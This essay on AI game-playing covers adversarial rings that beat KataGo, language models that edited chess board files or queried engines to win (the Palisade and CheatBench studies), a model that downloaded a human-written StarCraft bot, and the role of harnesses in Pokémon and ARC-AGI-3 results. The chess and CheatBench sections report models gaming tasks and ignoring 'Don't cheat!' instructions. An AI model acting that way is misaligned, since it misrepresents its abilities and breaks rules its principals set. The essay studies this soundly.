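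The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encircling | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Encircling | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Encircling | 65,536 | 56% |
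| KataGo after nine rounds | Encircling | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Encircling | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence increased the computation needed for an attack, and the program that had been through nine rounds rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. But small changes in the shape or position of the ring were enough to beat it again, although people would find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Learning to handle one kind of ring did not reliably help KataGo against others.

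The "gift" attack also involves a rule. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a dead group. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not have benefited KataGo even without the rule, so this is also an error of judgement and not a dispute about scoring. Like the passing attack, it works poorly when KataGo uses a lot of search.

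Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own habits may never have to learn to defend a ring, much as Phillip had never faced an opponent who crouched at the edge of the stage. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not train a strong program by a different method. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, which would require a way to find attacks with less computing power, since training the adversaries in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while people are attacking it.

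*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines a KataGo-style design with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in Seoul, but he received two handicap stones. The Korean journalist 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called his win in the second game the first by a professional over KataGo in an official match. Shin won the third by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He apparently did not use the encircling attack. Shin thus needed a two-stone head start, whereas Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given an older KataGo bot nine stones and won.

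## Chess: language models that changed the game's files instead of playing

Shin and Pelrine could affect KataGo only through their moves. In an experiment that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published in February 2025, language models playing chess could also access the computer that kept track of the board. Language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write replies and, increasingly, to operate computers. Some of them rewrote the position instead of playing on.

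Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish (2025) describe the experiment in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Companies train such models with reinforcement learning, usually on mathematics and programming problems.

### The board was a file

Each model played Black against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. The instructions began "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine". They named a script for submitting moves and told the model to look around before starting a game.

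The models sent commands to a computer through a harness, the software that connects a language model to its task. Gerson and Aditya, who later adapted the experiment, describe a cycle in which the model recorded what the last command had shown, revised its plan, chose its next goal and wrote the next command. The same computer held the program that ran the game, a file with the current position and a copy of Stockfish.

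The game continued from whatever position was in the file, and the model could change the file. An online chess site prevents this by keeping the board on its own computers and accepting only moves from players. This weakness would be a bad oversight in a test of chess skill, but Bondarenko and colleagues were studying whether models would exploit one like it.

Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* lists three methods the models used. One was to run a second copy of Stockfish and get moves from it. Another was to replace the opposing engine, presumably with a weaker one. The third was to overwrite the position with one that favoured Black. The new position could end the game at once, because Stockfish resigned when it rated its position 500 centipawns (five pawns) behind.

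Klein noticed that in a position the paper gives as an example, the white king can capture the black queen next to it, leaving a draw. If the paper prints the position correctly, the model found the file but misjudged the position.

### Attempts and wins

Bondarenko and colleagues counted attempts to cheat separately from wins, so a run could count as an attempt even if the model failed to change the result. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) lists using Stockfish to choose moves as one kind of cheating they found.

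According to Time magazine, the researchers ran hundreds of games with each of seven models between 10 January and 13 February 2025. Only two models tried to cheat without a hint from the researchers. OpenAI's o1-preview tried in 37 percent of its games and won 6 percent of all its games that way. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. The other five models were o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview.

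So about one in six of o1-preview's attempts worked. The attempt rate is the better measure of how readily a model looks for a way around the game, because the win rate also depends on how well the model can operate a computer.

An earlier report gave a much higher figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* said that o1-preview had done this in all five of its test runs. If the true rate had been 37 percent, five out of five would happen by chance less than once in a hundred tries:

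0.37⁵ = 0.7%

Volkov told Time that o1-preview's rate had been higher in preliminary tests and had then dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards. The researchers left those early results out of the final study. Ladish said the numbers were approximate because companies often alter their models without telling users. R1's figure may be too low, since heavy demand made DeepSeek's service unstable and R1 got less time to think than o1-preview.

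The paper's first version named o1-preview and R1 as models that often exploit the setup by default. A later version replaced o1-preview with o3, a newer OpenAI model. The widely reported figures of 37 and 6 percent are for o1-preview, which is no longer the paper's main example.

### How the wording changed the rates

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never tried to change the game under the normal instructions. When the researchers added that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", both models cheated more than two thirds of the time, Klein reports. They could have found a way to cheat before the change, but rarely looked for one until the researchers suggested that ordinary play would fail.

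*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) tested the effect of wording more systematically, using tic-tac-toe. The model played X in a position where O threatened to complete two diagonals, so X could not block both. The game existed only in the prompt, which described its files and listed the available actions, including editing those files. The model had one turn to choose an action, which was not carried out.

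Malmqvist put one of several short instructions in front of this description. The table shows how often each model chose to edit a file.

| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to succeed | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| You are an evil agent; aim to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

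(Malmqvist gives the average for the creative instruction as 77.3 percent, but the three figures average 74.7.)

Another instruction was never to consider a move that would lead to losing. Models given this instruction hardly ever edited a file, but they quit the game in 51 to 66 percent of cases, much as playfun had paused Tetris.

These results are weaker evidence than Palisade's about what a model would do on a real computer, because a model that chooses an action from a list does not have to find the exploit itself and may treat the situation as a story. But the results show that a model's average, such as Malmqvist's 37.1 percent for o3-mini, depends heavily on which prompts a researcher includes.

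### Did the instructions allow it?

Many readers objected that the models had only done as they were told. The prompt asked them to win, which they could not do by playing chess. It also gave them access to a computer, encouraged them to look around, and did not forbid them to change the game's files. Game developers and testers routinely edit such files without being accused of cheating.

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes a version of this objection from Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington. Bergstrom thought it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it solved the task with the moves available to it. David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that AI is not malicious but "extremely literal", so people have to state the rules they want it to follow. López adds that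 the result would show an alignment problem only if the models had been told to follow the rules and had still broken them.

An agent can game a specification without breaking a prohibition, as OpenAI's boat-racing agent did when it circled the lagoon, which nobody had forbidden. This supports the term "specification gaming" in the paper's title, but not the word "cheat", which implies that the player knew it was doing something wrong. Palisade Research itself later used that word, writing that models "sometimes cheat at chess by hacking their environment".

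A second reply is that chess has well-known rules, which language models can recite, and a person who agrees to play doesn't need to be told to leave the opponent's pieces alone. In a losing position, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the file. The remark is some evidence that the model distinguished a fair win from the one it was about to get. It also suggests that the model took the instruction to permit either, which is what the critics say. One remark from one game can't settle the question, particularly as a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its choice.

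Gerson and Aditya provide more useful evidence, because they gave the models a legitimate way to win. They tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in chess and in a larger version of noughts and crosses, with four in a row on a 6-by-6 board. In the version they describe in detail, a win earned 10 points and a draw or loss cost 1. The model could also buy a hint, which gave it the best next move. If it won after buying one hint at price c, its score was

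10 − c

A win without a hint was worth 10 points. Using a hint reduced that to 9 points when the penalty was 1, to 3 when it was 7, and to −1, the same as a loss, when it was 11. Changing the game carried no penalty, so a successful hack always earned the full 10 points.

The researchers varied the number of points a hint required, ran 20 games at each setting, and recorded whether the model bought a hint or tried to hack first. As hints required more points, all three models bought them less often and hacked more. At 11 points, they almost never bought one. Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to hack at a given setting and GPT-5 the least.

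If the models had treated hacking as just another permitted way to score, they would have had little reason to give up anything for a hint. The fact that they did suggests that something counted against hacking, perhaps a tendency to avoid cheating or the risk that the hack would fail. Gerson and Aditya do not claim to have identified the models' motives.

### Clearer instructions

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly on newer models. They started from a chess evaluation that Dean Valentine had published that September, in which the model could contact a chess engine running on the same computer. Getting moves from this engine during the game counted as cheating. In his prompt, Valentine described the aim as measuring the model's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no language model can do by its own play.

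Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence, so that the aim was to measure the model's chess ability "with other players". They ran 20 games with each version of the prompt:

| Model | Original sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 30% | 0% |

This strongly supports the critics. Most of the behaviour disappeared when the task no longer seemed impossible, even though the new sentence did not mention engines or cheating. The remaining 15 percent is only three games, so GPT-6 Astra's true rate with the new sentence could be from about 3 to 38 percent.

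However, some models still cheated when they could have won honestly. In the main *CheatBench* test, a model played chess or Go against another model from a favourable position. A file about its opponent showed how to contact a game engine. Trying to use the engine counted as cheating, even if the attempt failed, but finding this information did not. GPT-6 Sol tried to use the engine in 82 percent of games and Grok 4.7 in all of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did.

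Phan and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompt for four of the models. One version told them to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, and the other said "Don't cheat!" The researchers tested the reminders only in chess, but the first column below also includes Go, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | No reminder | "Do your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
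| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 73% | 87% |

By López's standard, the last two models do have an alignment problem, since they kept requesting moves from the engine after being told not to cheat. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 seem closer to Joerg's description, because they followed the rule once someone stated it. All of these models date from 2026, so we can't tell from the results how o1-preview would have responded to a clearer prompt.

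The clearest sign that a model knew a method was unintended comes from outside games, in a protein-design task in *CheatBench*. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs because that would misrepresent its abilities, then opened them with its next command. Across the benchmark, models also cheated slightly more often in runs where they said they suspected their honesty was being tested (75 percent) than in other runs (62 percent). That difference may reflect which models and tasks prompted such remarks, but it doesn't support the idea that models cheat only because they don't realize the task is a test of honesty.

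The objection therefore explains much of the behaviour in these experiments. The Palisade study is good evidence that some models look for other ways to win when they are told to win and cannot do so by playing chess, but it is poor evidence that they would break a rule they had been given.

### Finding the opening during one game

The Go adversary developed its attack over many training games, whereas o1-preview's network did not change while it played Stockfish. Within a single game, the model read the files, worked out in writing what they did, and tried something. It had presumably learned about files and chess engines in training, but no one had rewarded it for altering this particular game.

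*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* suggests that training still affects how often models exploit loopholes. The researchers compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, on eight tasks with loopholes, none of which was a board game. In every pair, the model with this extra training exploited the loopholes more often, by 32 to 170 percent. For DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the increase was at least 56 percent. The effect was much larger in programming tasks than in others, perhaps because much of these models' training was on programming.

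Ladish similarly told Time that when companies reward models for solving hard problems, "you train them to be relentless". But this can't fully explain the chess results, because o1, o3-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview were also reasoning models and made no attempts without a hint.

Early actions in a game can also affect whether a model hacks. Gerson and Aditya took four of o3's games and restarted them 20 times from just before each action and 20 times from just after it. If o3 hacked more often when restarted after an action than before it, the action had made hacking more likely. In the games where o3 went on to hack, the action with the largest effect was an attempt to read the opponent's program. The attempt always failed because the researchers had made the code unreadable, so o3 could not have learned anything useful from it. They do not know why it had this effect, and they did not see the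 effect in GPT-5.

They also found that models hacked more after trying and failing. Telling the models in the prompt that the task was hard did not always have the same effect, although a warning about Stockfish's strength was enough to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hack.

A switch-off test would be easy to run in the chess experiment by keeping the board on a separate computer and accepting only legal moves. It would almost certainly reduce o1-preview's win rate from 6 percent to zero, since none of the models could beat Stockfish by playing. Its wins were therefore no evidence of chess skill. But blocking this exploit would not change the model, which could look for another in its next task. The retraining test has no simple equivalent here, because the model never trained on the game. Changing the prompt, as Phan and colleagues did, is easier and more informative.

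A trained agent that has found an exploit also tends to repeat it, so people who watch a few games will probably see it. o1-preview, by contrast, left the files alone in 63 percent of its games, so someone who checked only three games would have had a 25 percent chance (0.63³) of missing the behaviour.

### Borrowed chess engines and a borrowed StarCraft bot

Similar disputes have arisen when models write a game-playing program instead of playing the game. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to write chess engines in various programming languages. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote one in Rust but used an existing Rust library to represent the board, generate moves and check that moves were legal. The researchers attribute this to the request, which did not rule out such libraries, and found that agents could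 follow a restriction once it was stated.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra took this further in StarSkirmish, a tournament between AI-developed bots for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. The model had been struggling to keep up with its competitors, according to a Kotaku report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). It then downloaded and ran a leading bot written by people, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026). Some saw this as cheating and others as resourcefulness.

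Using an existing bot was a sensible choice if the task was to enter the strongest possible bot, but it avoided the task if the model was meant to develop one. In either case, any games the model won with the borrowed bot would measure the skill of the people who wrote that bot.

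## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3: what the software around a language model contributes

The StarCraft bot that GPT-6 Astra borrowed is an extreme case of a common problem. When a language model plays a game through other people's software, that software may account for part of the model's success, even if nobody cheats. The harness in the chess experiments mostly passed commands and results back and forth, but the harnesses in the public Pokémon runs that began in 2025 did much more.

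Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s for Nintendo's handheld Game Boy. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in turn-based battles. The player earns eight badges by winning at eight "gyms", then must beat four strong opponents, the Elite Four, and finally the Champion. The game mostly waits for the player, so a model can think for a minute before pressing a button without being at a disadvantage.

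### One turn of the game

In February 2025 David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red. A turn went roughly like this:

1. The harness took a screenshot from the emulator and added an overlay to help Claude make sense of the scene. Hershey had Anthropic's coding agent write much of the software, including the overlay, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.
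2. It read facts from the game's memory. Futurism mentions the player's coordinates, and *The Blackout Strategy*, an essay about the stream, adds the health and condition of Claude's Pokémon, which a person would have to open a menu to check.
3. It supplied the "knowledge base", a set of notes that Claude had written on earlier turns.
4. Claude wrote out its reasoning and chose what to do. It could press buttons, change its notes or name a place to walk to.
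5. The harness pressed the buttons in the emulator. If Claude had named a place, a pathfinding program worked out the route first. Then the next turn began.

Playfun also read a game's memory but had no information about what the numbers meant. Here a programmer had already found and labelled the useful ones.

The pathfinding program changes what the game tests, because Claude can leave a room without having to navigate it. Suppose the exit is four squares to the left and three down, with a table in between. With buttons alone, Claude has to notice the table in a small, blocky picture, plan a way round it and make at least seven button presses in the right order. With the tool, Claude only has to name the exit, and an ordinary program plans the route and presses the buttons.

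Developers added this help because the models of 2025 were bad at reading the screen. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, calls their vision of the game "Really Bad". The experimenter considered adding a "Navigation Claude", a second copy of the model that would get a map and a goal and only give directions. The experimenter admitted this was a lot of spoon-feeding, but didn't want to spend about $1,500 on 50,000 steps to get through Mt. Moon, a cave near the start of the game.

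### The public runs

Other developers soon streamed Google's and OpenAI's models. The table shows how far some of the runs got. Pokémon Crystal is a later game in the series.

| Model | Game | Actions or steps | Hours | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own run | Red | About 35,000 | – | Three badges |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public stream | Red | More than 200,000 | – | Three badges |
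| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | About 106,500 | 816 | Finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 36,801 | 406 | Finished |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 | – | Finished |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 | – | Finished |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | – | About 425 | Finished |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | – | 108 | Finished |

Action counts are hard to compare because an action has no fixed size. It can be one button press or a walk across a town, and later Claude models could press a button six times and update their notes in a single turn. Hours are also hard to compare, because they depend on how long the model thinks and how busy the company's computers are. Gemini's second run took 65 percent fewer actions than its first, but the time fell by only half because the average action took 40 seconds instead of 28.

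A software engineer with no connection to Google built Gemini's harness. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes the first run as largely autonomous, but with significant technical support. The harness gave Gemini a map with detailed labels for individual squares, and observers considered this map one of the keys to its success.

The engineer also improved the harness during the first run, and at least once he tried to direct the play itself. When Gemini was lost in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with several floors, he told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze there. Gemini left the floor anyway, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. The instruction didn't help, but the changes to the harness probably did, and they made it unclear whether any single version of the harness could have finished the whole game.

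The second run was meant to answer that. The engineer writes in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his description of the project, that he wanted the run to be "fully uninterrupted" and to test all the improvements he had made along the way. Gemini finished the game again, in about a third as many actions. Google had updated the model between the runs, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the harness.

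TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 needed about a third as many steps as o3 to finish the game. This comparison is easier to interpret than the one between Claude and Gemini because the same project streamed both GPT-5 and o3, so differences in the harness probably mattered less.

### Why finishing first didn't settle the matter

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its game in 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got past three badges. When someone on Reddit asked the engineer who built Gemini's harness why Gemini had been so much more successful, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion." Many viewers, however, took the result to mean that Gemini was the better player. After Anthropic restarted its stream with Claude 4, the engineer restarted his own run so that people could watch both, but he asked them not to treat it as a serious competition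 because the harnesses were so different.

Write J(model, harness) for how far a model gets with a particular harness. Claude's harness is C and Gemini's is G. The difference between the two streams then has two parts:

J(Gemini, G) − J(Claude, C) = [J(Gemini, G) − J(Claude, G)] + [J(Claude, G) − J(Claude, C)]

The first bracket compares the two models in the same harness, which is what viewers wanted to know. The second is how much Claude would have gained by switching to Gemini's harness. Both depend on J(Claude, G), which nobody measured over a full game. Running a model for hundreds of hours is expensive, and the main developers each got free use of only one company's models.

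There is some weaker evidence about the first bracket. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports the early impressions of someone who had tried all three companies' models in a single harness. He found Gemini slightly better at identifying objects and clearly better at making a map for itself. But Gemini also made many mistakes that a better player would have avoided. In its second run it needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, and after some defeats it spent hours going back through a cave when it could have flown. The harness therefore probably explains most of the gap, but perhaps not all.

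The two Pokémon Crystal runs have the same problem. GPT-5.1 finished in about a quarter of the time Gemini 3 Pro took, but the two models again used different harnesses.

### Playing with less help

Claude eventually beat Pokémon Red, after more than a year of attempts with successive models. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes some of the improvement to new tools, such as one for saving a screenshot to look at later. Apart from the tools, Claude gradually got better at remembering, judging space and giving up on bad plans.

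Newer models have finished a Pokémon game with much less help. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5, it said the model had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, "with vision alone", whereas earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by someone who had built his own minimal harness, complains that Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts. Anthropic didn't define "minimal" either. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten FireRed from screenshots alone, on a public stream. So the best models of 2026 can finish the game without labelled maps or data from the game's memory. These runs don't show how much the models of 2025 depended on that help.

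*lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closer to answering it, because it tests the same models with and without a harness in several games. The harness has a perception module and a memory module. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, the perception module reads the positions from the game and gives them to the model as text. In 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles, the memory module helped more. The models did better with the harness, and the improvement was statistically significant.

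They also found that the harness made differences between models easier to see, which they count as an advantage. If every model fails almost at once without help, the benchmark can't rank them. But some of the help came from another model, OpenAI's o3. For games with complicated graphics, such as Super Mario Bros., o3 described the screen for the model under test. o3 also wrote the reflections in the memory module, so a weaker model's score with the harness partly reflects o3's abilities.

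VideoGameBench has almost no harness. Models get raw screenshots, press buttons, and have to keep up with the game in real time. According to the blog post about the FireRed run, the best model completed 0.48 percent of the games, and no model got beyond 0.9 percent of Pokémon Crystal. The harness may not explain the whole gap between these results and GPT-5.1's completed run, because GPT-5.1 was a newer model and played under a different time limit.

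Even a model that plays Pokémon from screenshots alone has a large advantage, because people have written so many guides to the game. Hershey's Claude had no special training on Pokémon Red, but it could name every gym leader and the order in which to fight them. *The Brave Wanderer*, by the same blogger, describes what happened when Claude played a fan-made Pokémon game for which it had never read a guide. It made a third of the progress it had made in a familiar game, walked into walls 3.4 times as often, repeated conversations 5.7 times as often, and cost 54 percent more to run. It kept its notes just as carefully as in the familiar game. The blogger concedes that this isn't a clean experiment, because the unfamiliar game also begins with a much harder maze.

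### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made entirely of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio to make 135 of them (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Anyone can play 25. The other 110 are private and harder, and the foundation uses half to test commercial models and half for a competition.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a square, and nothing changes until it acts. It gets no instructions and no goal, so it must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar pictures and anything resembling an existing game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it.

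The score depends on how many actions the agent uses to complete a level, compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores 25 percent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Using fewer actions than people earns a little extra, but the score is capped so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the average. The foundation's example of such a shortcut is a 2-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions.

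Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose an agent completes the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as people on each:

(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 0.25 = 10%

A low score therefore doesn't mean that the agent got nowhere.

A score of 100 percent is also more than an average person would get, because h excludes everybody who gave up. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. By contrast, a beginner set the old Atari baseline.

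Only actions in the game count toward the score. An agent can think for any length of time between moves, or write a simulation of the game and test a thousand plans in it, without lowering its score. The human testers could think ahead too, but they had no computer to do it for them.

### The rules about harnesses

The foundation originally refused to use harnesses for its official results. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation argued that a harness for these games contains human intelligence, while the benchmark is supposed to measure the model's. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed its best sequence in Atari.

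The foundation had also paid researchers to build more serious harnesses while looking at three of the public games, and then tried these harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another, the model scored 0 percent with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that models can perceive the games well enough and that the gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to new games.

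The second conclusion follows more easily than the first. A model that succeeds in one game can evidently read that game's grid, but another game's grid may be harder to read. *DiG-bench* (2026) treats perception and spatial reasoning as a possible source of the difficulty, and imitates five of the public games in short strings of text to remove that source. Some of the puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly.

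When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5 percent on the private games. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Two settings

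OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official software, which was itself a very plain harness.

This software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the short replies it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square, the history could hold at most 42 grids. In one public game, a level takes people about 50 actions, so the model could lose the beginning of the level before reaching the end.

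OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and had the model summarise a long history instead of losing it. Both are standard in OpenAI's products. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had trained the model with access to its earlier reasoning. As in a switch-off test, some of the 25 points may therefore come from the unfamiliar conditions rather than the loss of memory itself. A model trained from the start to keep everything important in its visible notes might have lost less.

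According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, with no company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It has since changed its policy and now publishes two results. The "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Neither contains advice about the games.

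ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's next major model on the private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score with the adapter was 34 points above the best Standard score, and the whole run cost less. Extra reasoning helped a great deal when the harness later discarded it, but hardly at all when the model could keep it. With the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels.

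Oddly, in the Standard column, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because, without a private place to think, it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carried forward.

News reports widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent, scored with the adapter, to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mismatch and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

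The newest results are from December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them for three companies' models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Harnesses built for the games

Some developers have built software that does much more than preserve a model's memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan the next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema and 13.33 percent without it.

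Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. This favours Schema slightly but can't explain a gain of 82 points. The use of public games is a bigger concern, because anyone building a harness can study them. By the end of July, Tycho, another entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, had scored 100 percent on them.

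The competition uses private games, so it is a better test of whether such methods work on new ones. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. It runs an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card without internet access. Nobody trained the model on the test games. The entry's agents use short series of actions to test ideas about a game, then record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files they can consult later.

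These scores weaken the foundation's early conclusion that a specially built harness helps only with games its designers have seen. A good method for investigating unfamiliar puzzles evidently carries over to other puzzles of the same kind, though whether it would help with anything else is unknown. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the result doesn't show how much the harness alone contributed.

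### Does the harness belong in the score?

The case against harnesses is that they hide what a model can't do. When a program finds routes through a Pokémon town that the model can't find itself, someone who sees only "Gemini beats Pokémon" may expect the model to manage in a new place where no one has written such a program. The ARC Prize Foundation adds that a truly general AI wouldn't need people to prepare it for each new task, and the human testers played without such preparation.

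OpenAI responds that no one can test a model by itself, because every test involves choices about prompts, memory and settings, and using a plain harness is as much a choice as using an elaborate one. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings people use in practice, since those results predict what users will get. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* similarly stresses that its minimal harness is the one developers already put into their products.

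Techniques that start in the harness can also become part of the model. The foundation notes that asking a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, which OpenAI later built into o1. It expects the same to happen to the best ideas in today's harnesses. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to rely on the model and a few general tools. It cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led a software repair test in late 2024 with only a command line and a text editor.

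OpenAI has the better argument about memory. Letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no knowledge of any game, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's score on games OpenAI had never seen. The foundation's objection is much stronger against labelled maps and pathfinding, because a person has already solved part of the problem, as with OpenAI Five's direct access to game data. A harness that works unchanged on games its designers haven't seen is therefore much easier to defend as part of the system than one that people revise whenever the model gets stuck.

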